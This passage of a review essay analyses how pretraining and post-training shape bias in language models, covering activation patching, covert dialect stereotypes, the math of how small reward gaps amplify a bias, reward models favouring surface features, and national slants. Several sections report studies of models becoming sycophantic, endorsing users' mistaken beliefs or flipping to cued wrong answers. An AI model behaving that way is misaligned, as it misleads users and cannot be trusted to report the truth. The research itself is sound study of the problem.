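Itzhak and colleagues distinguish latent bias, the internal patterns a model acquires in pretraining, from observed bias, how those patterns appear in its answers. On their account, fine-tuning brings out and adjusts a bias that was already latent. They inferred latent bias from the way models with the same base resembled each other after different fine-tuning, and didn't measure it directly.

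A base model might score near zero on a bias test because it can't follow the questions. Its answers would then be more or less random, and random answers show no bias. On MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, base OLMo scored 28.6% and base T5 scored 23.0%. If this is the reason, bias can appear only after fine-tuning teaches the model to answer, but exchanging one ordinary instruction dataset for another won't remove it.

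Chance also affects the observed bias. Three copies of OLMo, trained on the same Tulu 2 data with different seeds, scored −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27 for status-quo bias. The three-seed averages were steadier, and across all the biases they correlated with the scores of the original fine-tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Anyone who compares one base model with one fine-tuned version, as most studies do, could mistake a difference between seeds for an effect of post-training.

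### Activation patching

Yahia and colleagues looked for latent stereotype bias inside the network. As a model processes a sentence, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Activation patching tests which activations a behaviour depends on by disrupting the model's input, then restoring the original activations at one location at a time.

Take the sentence pair about lazy and diligent Italians. The researchers first ran the model normally, saved its activations and recorded how strongly it favoured the stereotype. They then added random noise to the numbers that represent "Italy", so that the model could hardly tell which country the sentence was about, and the preference shrank. Finally they kept the noise but restored the saved activation at one token and one layer. If the preference returns, that spot carries information that the bias depends on. The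 share it recovers is

(restored preference − noisy preference) / (normal preference − noisy preference)

A value of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none.

They did this for gender, race and profession in small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, from the OLMo 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. In each family, the bias depended on nearly the same layers and token positions before and after post-training. The recovered share never differed by more than 0.17 between the two versions at any layer, for any of the three token positions they examined. They also patched across versions, restoring the post-trained model with activations saved from the base model, and the reverse. At the first layer, for the word that names the group, this worked as well as using the model's own activations. The recovered share changed by at most 0.024, within the margin of error.

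This is good evidence that post-training leaves the mechanism behind a stereotype in place, though it's less surprising than it sounds. Yahia and colleagues also compared the models' weights before and after post-training. On a scale where 1 means that two sets of weights point in the same direction, the scores ranged from 0.987 to 0.9999. Swapping activations between models this similar should work, especially at the first layer, where the model has done little processing of the word. The same test would probably show that most of a base model's knowledge survives post-training.

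The strength of the stereotypes changed more than their location. The researchers measured strength as the average difference in log-probability per token between the stereotyped sentence and its opposite. The table shows the change in strength from the base version to the post-trained one.

| Model | Gender | Race | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | +8.1% | −2.6% | +14.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | +2.2% | −4.0% | +9.7% |
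| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.4% | −1.8% | −8.9% |

Yahia and colleagues conclude that post-training changes stereotypes modestly and in different directions. But only three of the nine changes have a 95% interval that excludes zero, and all three are increases: gender and profession in OLMo 2, and profession in Qwen 2.5. The interval for the 8.9% fall in Llama 3.2 runs from −19.6% to +2.1%. There is therefore some evidence that post-training strengthened a few stereotypes, but no firm evidence that it weakened any.

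Even the largest increase may have occurred because post-training made some adjectives more probable than others, whoever they describe, rather than because it strengthened a stereotype. In OLMo 2, the preference for stereotyped sentences about professions rose from 0.198 to 0.226. When noise obscured the name of the profession, the preference rose almost as much, from 0.097 to 0.121, so most of the increase depended little on which profession the sentence named.

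### Overt and covert stereotypes

Sentence probabilities like these don't show what an assistant will say. A model can give "lazy" a high probability after the name of a group and still decline to call anyone lazy in conversation. Researchers therefore distinguish overt stereotypes, which appear when a prompt names the group, from covert ones, which appear when the prompt only hints at it.

Dialect is a convenient hint. In 1960 psychologists introduced the matched-guise test, in which people hear the same passage in two accents and then judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted it to language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). They gave models tweets in African American English and versions with the same meaning in Standard American English, each followed by words such as "He is". For each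 trait t, the score is the average over all pairs of

log [ p(t | African American English) / p(t | Standard American English) ]

A positive score means the trait is more strongly associated with African American English. Many of the traits come from a series of studies, begun at Princeton in 1933, in which students matched adjectives to ethnic groups. Hofmann and colleagues reported that training on human feedback made models more favourable to Black people when the prompt named their race, but did not improve the associations with the dialect. However, they compared finished models, which can differ in more than their feedback training.

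In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of Llama 3 8B themselves, using three methods of preference training, including DPO, and Anthropic's public data on helpful and harmless answers. One method used a separate reward model, which can introduce values of its own. Before this training, the model associated both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with the standard dialect. None of the methods changed this pattern much. The results were similar with three rounds of training instead of one, with other preference data, and with a different base model (Mistral 7B).

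The DPO run raised the covert score of the average trait by 0.175, with a standard deviation of only 0.031 across traits. Nearly every trait therefore moved by about the same amount, which left favourable and unfavourable traits where they were relative to each other. When the prompts named the race, scores fell by 0.365 on average with a standard deviation of 0.232, so the traits changed places. This fits the claim that overt stereotypes are easier to alter. But when the researchers put supervised fine-tuning before DPO, which is the usual order for an assistant, neither kind moved much, with average changes of 0.053 for covert and −0.032 for overt.

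These were small training runs with LoRA, on preference data not written with dialect in mind. Meta's assistant version, Llama 3 Instruct, went through far more post-training, and its covert associations were among the most uniform across traits that Barnhart and colleagues measured. They count this as a partial success that introduced a new bias, because the model now associated almost every trait with Standard American English. But if good and bad traits shifted alike, the model may just be less likely to follow a tweet in dialect with any adjective on the list. On that reading, extensive post-training did reduce the covert stereotype.

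Tweets in dialect also differ from their translations in spelling and formality. And with only two dialects, researchers can't tell whether a model that marks down African American English is reacting to a racial group or to any low-status way of writing. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji addressed the second problem by adding Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They wrote 260 sets of sentences with the same meaning in all four varieties and had ten open-weight models judge the writer as a tenant, a neighbour and a roommate. Across more than half a million scores, they found that models can attach different stereotypes to different dialects. The models are recent, so the problem isn't limited to those that Hofmann and colleagues tested.

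### Stereotypes in tasks that don't look like bias tests

Post-training may teach a model to recognize the usual form of a bias test. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) compares models across tasks that vary in how obviously they test for bias. Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini showed much less stereotyping on the obvious tasks than on the less obvious ones. xAI's Grok 4.1, which the researchers class as less aligned, gave stereotyped answers at a high rate on every task, averaging above 0.82, where 0.5 is neutral, and rarely refused. The researchers infer that safety training produces the gap. That is plausible, but the models come from different companies and also differ in pretraining.

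*Aligned but Blind* (2025) has a better comparison, between Llama 3 70B with and without post-training. When prompts asked about race explicitly, the post-trained model agreed with stereotypes almost 0% of the time. When the task was to associate words such as "black" and "white" with other words, it made the stereotyped link in nearly 100% of cases. The gap was much smaller without post-training. The model's activations showed that in the association task, the post-trained model often did not represent "black" and "white" as races. The researchers argue that it therefore had no cue to suppress the stereotype, and that making it more aware of race can reduce the bias.

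If they are right, post-training not only hid the stereotype but also made its covert version stronger. The increase could also arise because a base model follows this kind of task less reliably. Its haphazard answers would pull its score towards chance, as may have happened with the base models in the cross-tuning experiment.

*Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) looks for bias in the length of a model's reasoning rather than in its answers. *Nature Machine Intelligence* accepted the paper in July 2026, according to Lai's Diversity Science Lab. Lee and Lai adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words and faces with two keys and usually respond faster when the pairings fit a stereotype. They told models to "always categorize men as related to career and women as related to family", or the reverse, then asked them to categorize a name such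 as Steve. They counted the tokens each model generated before answering, across ten such tests and 12,920 prompts per model.

OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more reasoning tokens on average when the instruction went against the usual association. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 8B showed the same pattern on most tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned longer about the stereotyped pairings in the gender tests and all three race tests, and often wrote that the task looked like a test of bias.

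The models also refused different instructions. Nearly all refusals came in the race tests, where either instruction ties one group to unpleasant words. About 85% of o3-mini's refusals came when the instruction went against the stereotype, which in these tests meant tying White Americans to unpleasant words. For Claude, 84% came when the instruction followed the stereotype. Lee and Lai attribute this to differences in safety training, though they could not vary the training to test this.

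These results show that finished models still process stereotyped and counter-stereotyped pairings differently, but it's less clear that this difference is a bias. A model that follows the instruction gives the right answer in both conditions. All five models also reasoned for longer when told to call flowers unpleasant and insects pleasant, so the extra reasoning may just be a check on an instruction that looks like a mistake. The human test has a similar problem. *New study challenges the core assumption behind the world's most widely used* (Dolan, 2026) reports an analysis of about 109,000 sessions, which suggests that people's efforts to avoid errors affect the scores more than automatic prejudice does. Lee and Lai also didn't test any base models, so their results can't show which stage of training produced the difference.

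Reasoning may also weaken a covert stereotype without any change to the weights. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports reductions of up to 91% in some settings when models reason before they answer, although the effect varied with the model and the type of bias. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) found covert biases in all ten models they studied, and reasoning did not significantly reduce them. The 91% figure is a maximum, so the two results may not differ much.

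### When bias in the pretrained model predicts little

A stereotype can survive post-training and still have little effect on the decisions people use a model for. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) found something like this in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a fill-in model like BERT, to guess people's occupations from their online biographies and, separately, to detect toxic comments. Reducing the pretrained model's bias before fine-tuning did little to make the resulting classifiers fairer. How differently the classifiers treated groups depended more on the fine-tuning data. Pretraining still played a part, since simply changing how often certain words appeared together in the fine-tuning data didn't help a pretrained model either.

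The two teams studied different kinds of fine-tuning, which could explain why this finding seems to contradict that of Itzhak and colleagues. Steed and colleagues trained each classifier on many labelled examples of the exact decision it would later make. If most surgeons in the training biographies are men, the classifier can learn to associate surgeons with men, whatever the pretrained model contained. An assistant's instruction data covers thousands of tasks, with few examples of each. It may include few or no examples of comparing two job applicants, so when a recruiter asks for that comparison, associations from pretraining can affect the answer more.

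Given the 2022 result, a developer who lowers a base model's score on sentence pairs still can't assume that the model's decisions will become fairer. Jia and colleagues found that finished assistants with stronger covert associations made more discriminatory choices in medical decision tasks, which is some evidence that these associations matter. But no training took place between their two measurements, so the finding doesn't show that a base model's score would have predicted the same choices.

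Steed and colleagues' finding applies most directly to organizations that fine-tune a model on their own records. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its past triage decisions, for example, has more reason to examine those decisions than the pretraining text.

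## How training on preferences adds to or strengthens a bias

In preference training, developers score a model's answers and make the higher-scoring ones more likely. Mathematically, a slight bias in the scores can become a large bias in what the model writes.

### The reward formula

Developers want high scores, but they also want to keep the fluent model they started with. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from it. For a given prompt, let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, p(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. Training aims to maximize

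Σ p(y) r(y) − λ Σ p(y) log [p(y) / p₀(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The starting model has usually already gone through supervised fine-tuning.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best p. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, one adds the term μ(Σ p(y) − 1) and sets the derivative with respect to each p(y) to zero:

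r(y) − λ (log [p(y) / p₀(y)] + 1) + μ = 0

Solving for p(y) gives

p(y) = p₀(y) e^(r(y)/λ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The new probability is therefore proportional to the old one times exp(reward/λ). Z cancels when one answer's probability is divided by another's, and taking logarithms gives the form that GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*:

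log [p(A) / p(B)] = log [p₀(A) / p₀(B)] + [r(A) − r(B)] / λ

The new log-odds equal the old log-odds plus the reward gap divided by λ. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is based on the same equation and increases the reward gap divided by λ.

### From 60/40 to 92/8

Suppose a model writes stories about a doctor, who is "he" in 60% of them and "she" in 40%. The log-odds of "he" are log(60/40), or about 0.41. Now suppose the stories with "he" get a reward 0.2 higher, and λ is 0.1. The gap adds 0.2/0.1 = 2 to the log-odds, for a total of 2.41. Those are odds of about 11 to 1, so the doctor becomes "he" in about 92% of the stories. The table gives the share of stories with "he" for other values.

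| λ | No reward gap | Gap of 0.2 for "he" | Gap of 0.2 for "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 65% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 92% | 17% |
| 0.05 | 60% | 99% | 3% |

With no reward gap, the split stays at 60/40 however weak the penalty is. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities. A reward that is neutral about gender therefore preserves the model's existing bias, which may be one reason ordinary post-training leaves so many stereotypes in place. Removing the bias takes a reward gap in the other direction. In this example, a gap of 0.04 in favour of "she" would produce an even split, and a larger gap would make "she" more likely than "he".

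A small reward gap can also outweigh the model's starting bias. Under the usual formula for turning rewards into preferences, a gap of 0.2 means that raters choose the "he" story 55 times in 100. Hardly anyone would notice that lean when reading the labels, but it moves the model from 60/40 to 92/8. In a more extreme case from GX-Chen and colleagues, λ is 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, and a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than 10⁴³.

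In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) examine whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) preserves the split in raters' preferences. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and there is no penalty, the best policy is to give that answer every time, which they call preference collapse. They also show that the penalty passes on the starting model's bias even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly. In the doctor example, a λ of 1 would reproduce the raters' 55/45 split exactly if the model had started at 50/50. Since it started at 60/40, it ends at 65/35.

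These figures show where training would end up if it ran to completion with a flexible enough model. Developers often stop earlier, so the figures indicate the direction and potential size of a change but do not predict the actual result.

The example also gives every "he" story the same reward. In practice rewards vary within each group of answers, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens then. If a share s of the starting model's answers has some unwanted trait, training changes that share by

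s (1 − s) (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of e^(r/λ) over the answers with the trait and m₀ the average over the rest. When s is close to 0 or 1, the change is small unless the difference between the averages is very large. A moderate reward gap therefore has most effect on questions where the starting model wavers.

Averages of exponentials depend heavily on the few highest scores. Suppose every accurate answer gets a reward of 0.1, while 90% of flattering answers get 0 and 10% get 0.5. The flattering answers have a lower average reward, 0.05, and at λ = 1 training makes them rarer. But at λ = 0.1, m₁ is about 15.7 and m₀ about 2.7, so flattery becomes more common, and a developer who checked only the average rewards would predict the opposite.

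### Where reward gaps come from

Raters may prefer a certain kind of answer. Shapira and colleagues show how such a preference becomes a reward gap in the case of sycophancy. A reward model can learn to score one kind of answer above the other only from pairs that set an agreeing answer against a correcting one. If the raters' average log-odds on those pairs favour agreement, an ideal reward model will on average score agreement higher. Agreement can win most of the comparisons and still score lower on average, because a few large losses can outweigh many narrow wins.

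To see how common such gaps are, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but the endorsements did on roughly 30–40%.

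The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They had a fine-tuned model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on prompts with a gap in favour of agreement and reduced it on the others. The model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

They can't say why raters would reward agreement with a false belief. Agreement may feel more supportive, or the rater may share the mistake. If the rater shares it, the problem should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. This is a conjecture they haven't tested.

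Raters also tend to prefer typical answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which annotators favoured answers that already had a high probability under a base model, even among answers matched for correctness. This preference pushes in the same direction as the model's existing bias. If the reward includes a small bonus of k log p₀(y) for typical answers, then by the reward formula, training raises each starting probability to the power 1 + k/λ and rescales, which sharpens the distribution just as a low sampling temperature does. If k and λ are both 0.1, a 60/40 split becomes 69/31, even though the raters have no view about doctors and gender.

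The choice of answers shown to raters can also create a bias. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a preference dataset in which the default answers from Llama 3.3 70B overwhelmingly expressed one set of values, centred on self-expression. The recorded human preferences leaned the same way, partly because the raters had few alternatives to choose from. Different raters might not have removed this slant, since it came partly from the model that wrote the answers.

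### Reward models that over-rely on surface features

A reward model can also give higher scores for features that its raters don't prefer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this with five surface features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite one answer to each of 100 questions to exaggerate the feature without changing anything else. GPT-4o then rewrote the result to undo the exaggeration, so that both versions being compared were its rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority view with the scores of four reward models, all trained on the same public preference collection, Skywork.

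The reward models scored the list-formatted version higher 89.5% of the time and the longer version higher 60.1% of the time. Across the five features, their choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, it did so in more than half of cases, which is worse than choosing at random.

The reward models' most lopsided preference was for lists, but people liked lists about as much, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of the pairs involving lists. Whether this preference is a bias depends on whether one trusts the raters. The evidence that reward models depart from their raters comes mainly from how they judge jargon and vagueness.

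Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the cause in a sample of 2,500 pairs from the training data. When only one of the two answers used a list, it was labelled the better answer 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. If the answers differed in no other way, 54.4% would imply a reward gap of 0.18, nearly the size of the gap in the doctor example. But in real data, jargon may come with expertise, and raters may have been rewarding the expertise. A reward model that learns to score the jargon itself will then misjudge answers that have one without the other, and the rewritten pairs test for this error.

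On those pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The researchers describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences, but the opposite signs matter more because they show that people, on average, mildly disliked the exaggerated features while the reward models favoured them. Collecting more labels of the same kind might not fix this problem, because the labels don't separate the feature from the quality it usually accompanies.

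The team tried to correct this by training the reward models further on pairs in which the rejected answer had an exaggerated feature, along with some ordinary examples. Disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Even before this training, the reward models had chosen the flattering version less often than people did, so training them further against flattery increased their disagreement with people.

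General-purpose models often replace human raters as judges, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured the sycophantic version in about 75–85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people. These models date from 2024 and 2025, but the problem has persisted despite several attempts to fix it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five high-quality reward models, including the best available, and still found biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence. It also discovered that scores depended on the order of the answers and on the writing styles of particular models.

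### Cue-induced biases

Some biases depend on something irrelevant in the prompt. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies seven cues that can pull a model towards a wrong answer in a multiple-choice test. In one, the user suggests the wrong answer. In another, the researchers insert a fake earlier turn in which the assistant has already committed to the wrong answer. Others use an irrelevant fact, a bad argument, or worked examples with wrong answers or misleading patterns.

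The researchers asked each question with and without the cue, and counted a flip when the model answered correctly without it but gave the suggested wrong answer with it. They compared the base and assistant versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In four of the five, the base version had 0.2% to 4% as many flips as the assistant version. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, flipped 11 times as a base model and 5,953 times as an assistant.

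Those are ratios of counts, and the base models also had far fewer correct answers to lose. The table uses the researchers' counts to show flips as a share of all cases where the model either flipped or kept the right answer.

| Model | Base: cases | Base: flipped | Assistant: cases | Assistant: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,173 | under 1% | 12,686 | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,987 | 2% | 16,458 | 32% |
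| Mistral 7B | 1,437 | 7% | 11,290 | 50% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3,707 | 8% | 11,046 | 65% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10,248 | 54% | 15,583 | 24% |

The contrast is still large for the first four. Gupta and colleagues conclude that post-training largely shapes this susceptibility, and they cite the networks' internal activations as evidence. For each cue, they averaged the assistant's activations over the questions where it changed its answer and over those where it kept its answer, then used the difference between the two averages as a direction. Subtracting that direction while the model answered restored the right answer in 7–20% of the cases where it had changed, compared with under 5% for a random direction. In the four base models, the activations carried only a weak trace of the cues, clearest for the user's suggestion.

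But, as in the cross-tuning experiment, the base models may look unbiased only because they can't do the test. A model that answered "A" to everything would be right on about a quarter of four-option questions, and no cue would ever change its answer. Something like this may have happened on one of the tests, where the base versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo each kept the right answer on exactly 81 questions and flipped on none. That would be a strange coincidence if they were answering the questions on their merits. The researchers note that base models rarely produced a readable answer on the test with misleading arguments. Models that weren't doing the task would also be expected to show only weak traces of the cues in their activations.

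The exception, Qwen 2.5, makes this explanation more plausible. Its developers used earlier assistant models to filter and partly write its pretraining data, so the base model may have learned to answer questions like an assistant. It answered many more questions correctly, and it followed the cues more than its assistant version did. The other four comparisons therefore can't distinguish learning to follow cues from learning to answer questions. Either way, the bias that users encounter appears only after post-training.

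Most sycophancy also doesn't seem to begin in preference training. In the released OLMo 2 checkpoints, Gupta and colleagues found that the flip rate jumped from 5.3% to 57.7% during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began. The internal directions at that point already closely resembled those of the finished model. This result covers only one family of models, but it is compatible with Shapira and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning increased sycophancy further, since a reward gap can change behavior most when the starting model sometimes gives in and sometimes doesn't.

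The models also don't share a single tendency to go along with whatever the prompt suggests. The directions for different cues overlapped strongly in Qwen but hardly at all in Llama. Even a user's suggestion and a fake earlier answer, which both give the model an answer to adopt, had different directions in all five model families. A developer who trains away one of these biases can't assume that the others will disappear too.

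### From biased labels to a biased model

Comparing models before and after training can't show that the labels caused a change. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tested whether labels have this effect by adding a known bias to them. For each person, the task was to recommend either a job held mostly by women or one held mostly by men. They varied the person's apparent gender through names and pronouns and kept the other details the same.

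The researchers took a set of preference labels and, with probability q, flipped each one that went against the gender stereotype. They trained reward models on the altered labels, used each reward model to pick the best of several candidate answers, and fine-tuned a language model on the chosen answers. As q rose, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b recommended the stereotypical job more often. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B gave similar results. The researchers varied only the labels, so the labels caused the increase.

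The bias also spread to film recommendations, although the training included no films. The trained models became more likely to recommend to women the films that women rate more highly, and to men the films that men rate more highly. An audit limited to the subject of the preference data would have missed this.

A different kind of reward model passed on much less of the bias. Gaebler and colleagues had a model score each answer on a long list of specific behaviours, drawn from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, and used a weighted sum of the scores as the reward. One item measured whether the answer treated comparable people differently, but none recorded which gender benefited. The reward could therefore penalize discrimination but could not directly favour stereotypical recommendations, and their share barely changed as q rose.

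The weights can also expose a bias that nobody added deliberately. When the researchers had Gemma rank answers according to the constitution and fitted the weights to its rankings, sycophancy got a positive weight, even though the constitution discourages it. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for gpt-oss. The researchers could see this incentive, which an ordinary reward model would have spread across billions of numbers, and turn it into a penalty. The trained models then became less sensitive to the user's stated opinion.

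The method optimised the models less strongly than a typical training run does. The models imitated the best answers from a fixed set, without reinforcement learning to push them towards new ways of scoring well. With reinforcement learning, a model might exploit gaps in the list of behaviours, and an ordinary reward model might pass on more bias than it did here.

### Values that reward models inherit

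Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that two reward models trained on identical preference labels can have different values. Developers normally make a reward model by copying an existing language model and training the copy to output a score, so it starts with whatever the language model learned earlier.

The researchers examined ten leading public reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They had each model score a list of one-word answers to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The words came from a dictionary psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals, with words like "freedom" and "success", and communion covers relationships, with words like "love" and "family".

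Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, as it should if the scores reflect values rather than a tendency to score certain words highly. The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, or about four-tenths of a standard deviation, which the researchers call a medium effect. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for the Gemma models included five communion words and no agency words. For the Llama models, the averages were 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

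These reward models came from several developers, who could have used different data. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. The gap between the two was widest at the start. It narrowed early in training, levelled off about a third of the way through, and still had not closed after 77,000 pairs from Skywork.

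Both starting points were assistant versions, so Meta's and Google's own post-training could have created the difference. To check this, the researchers compared the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to the same words, and found the difference in the pretrained versions too. They also used the reward formula in reverse. Any two language models can be treated as the versions before (p₀) and after (p) some preference training, and λ log[p(y)/p₀(y)] then gives the reward that would turn the first into the second, up to a constant. The researchers adjusted this reward to stop very improbable words from dominating. When they calculated it for turning the small Gemma assistant into the small Llama one, "Freedom" was at the top and "Love" was close to the bottom. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models they tried, and the gap between the two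 words' scores mostly grew with model size.

More preference data reduced the difference between reward models built on Llama and Gemma, but did not always remove it. When the researchers varied the number of pairs in a second dataset from 13,000 to 106,000, it took about 100,000 to remove most of the difference. Reward models built on Qwen, which leaned even further towards communion than Gemma, remained distinct from both with that much data. In another team's reward models, a large gap between Llama and Gemma remained after more than 630,000 pairs. That team used a method designed to preserve the original model's language abilities, which may also have preserved its values, so the result is weak evidence of how much data an ordinary reward model would need.

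The question of what the greatest thing ever is has no correct answer, and favoring "love" or "freedom" isn't clearly a bias. The test also relied on one-word answers, and the researchers didn't train assistants with these reward models to see how much of the difference would reach users. Still, the difference didn't come from the raters, and a reward model could inherit a harmful bias in the same way.

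When a developer builds the reward model and the assistant from the same language model, that model's leanings enter the reward formula twice, through p₀ and through r. The reward gap then points the same way as the existing bias and strengthens it, as happens with the raters' taste for typical answers. When the two come from different language models, the assistant can pick up a leaning that its own pretraining never gave it. Replacing the preference labels with others of the same kind would probably leave much of this leaning in place, while building the reward model on a different language model would change it. By the counterfactual test, at least part of the source is therefore the pretraining of the language model behind the reward model. Someone comparing checkpoints might blame the labels instead, because they would see the leaning appear during preference training.

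## Political and national slants that appear after post-training

Stereotypes from pretraining mostly survive post-training. By contrast, several teams report that base models look roughly neutral on political and national questions, while the assistants built from them show a slant. If they are right, searching the web text will not reveal the source. But as in the cross-tuning and cue experiments, a base model may look neutral only because it can't do the test.

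### National slant in seven pairs of models

Bladon and Bent compared the base and chat versions of seven models with 7 to 9 billion weights each: Mistral from France, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 4 from the United States, and Qwen 2.5, Baichuan 2, Yi 1.5 and GLM 4 from China. Their test uses 79 short accounts of incidents between two countries, such as an aircraft being shot down in foreign airspace. The accounts cover 13 types of incident, from border skirmishes to trade disputes. They filled in the names from 28 pairs of countries and ran the test in English, French and Chinese.

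The model answers A or B when asked which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent averaged the log-odds over both orders of the countries to cancel out any habit of picking A. A model that favours China should choose China on the first question and its opponent on the second. If it names the same country both times, it is probably reacting to the wording, so they kept only the 31 accounts on which the preference flipped between the questions in at least 70% of the combinations of model and language. A looser rule that kept 75 accounts gave results in the same directions.

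In English, the base version of Qwen 2.5 had log-odds of −0.15 for favouring China, or odds of about 0.86 to 1. Post-training raised the log-odds to +2.91, or odds of 18 to 1, multiplying the odds by about 21. The 18-fold shift reported in the paper's abstract is actually the final odds. The table gives the log-odds for the four Chinese models.

| Model | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 |
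| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 |

All three Western models moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Post-training therefore shifted every one of the seven models except Yi towards its maker's side.

Qwen's lean persisted across different wordings of the question. Telling it to answer as neutrally as possible reduced the lean by 56% on one question and 36% on the other. Among invented countries, Qwen favoured the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" most and the English-sounding "Bretherland" least, so the lean doesn't depend on facts about real countries.

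### How much the seven pairs show

Qwen is the only Chinese model that ended up clearly in favour of China. Six of the seven models shifted in the same direction, but this isn't statistically significant, because a split at least this lopsided would have a probability of 0.125 if each model were equally likely to shift either way. The six include GLM, whose base version the researchers set aside elsewhere as atypical. Without GLM, the count is five of six and the probability rises to 0.22. A test that accounts for the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032, but Qwen and Mistral make up nearly two-thirds of the total shift.

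It's also unclear whether the Western models favoured their makers' countries. Mistral is French, but its chat version scored −1.46 on favouring France when the researchers asked in English, and favoured France only when they asked in French, at +0.45. The Western models also leaned against China least when its opponent was the United States, which is hard to explain as a bias towards America.

The base models' neutrality is the weakest part of the evidence. Mistral's base version gave A and B a combined probability of 0.04% in English, so its score means little. The other six gave the two letters at least 99%, but a model can choose a letter without following the question, and averaging then gives a score near zero. Bladon and Bent accept that base models may have preferences the test doesn't reveal. Such hidden preferences are less likely in Qwen, because its base version answered far more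 multiple-choice questions correctly than the other base models did when Gupta and colleagues tested them. Qwen is therefore the best single case for a slant that post-training created.

But Qwen's lean towards China almost disappeared from its choices when the chat models had to reason for a sentence or two before choosing. Each choice scored +1 for China or −1 for the other country, and Qwen averaged +0.03. It tended to choose whichever country was labelled B and write reasons to match. The probabilities behind its choices still favoured China, with log-odds of +0.84, or odds of about 2.3 to 1. Mistral and Gemma averaged −0.50 and −0.42, so their lean against China did show in their choices.

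The comparison also can't show which part of post-training is responsible, or whether any developer intended the result. Training for another purpose, such as teaching models when to refuse requests, could have shifted their preferences as a side effect.

### State media in the pretraining text

Pretraining can also create a national slant that survives post-training. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) further pretrained Llama 2 13B, which had seen little Chinese, on news articles that the Chinese government had scripted, then gave it ordinary post-training in English. With only 6,400 of these articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions were almost 80% of the time more favourable to the government than those of a copy without the extra articles. Unscripted articles from state-controlled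 media and random Chinese web pages had weaker effects, so the scripted text itself made a difference.

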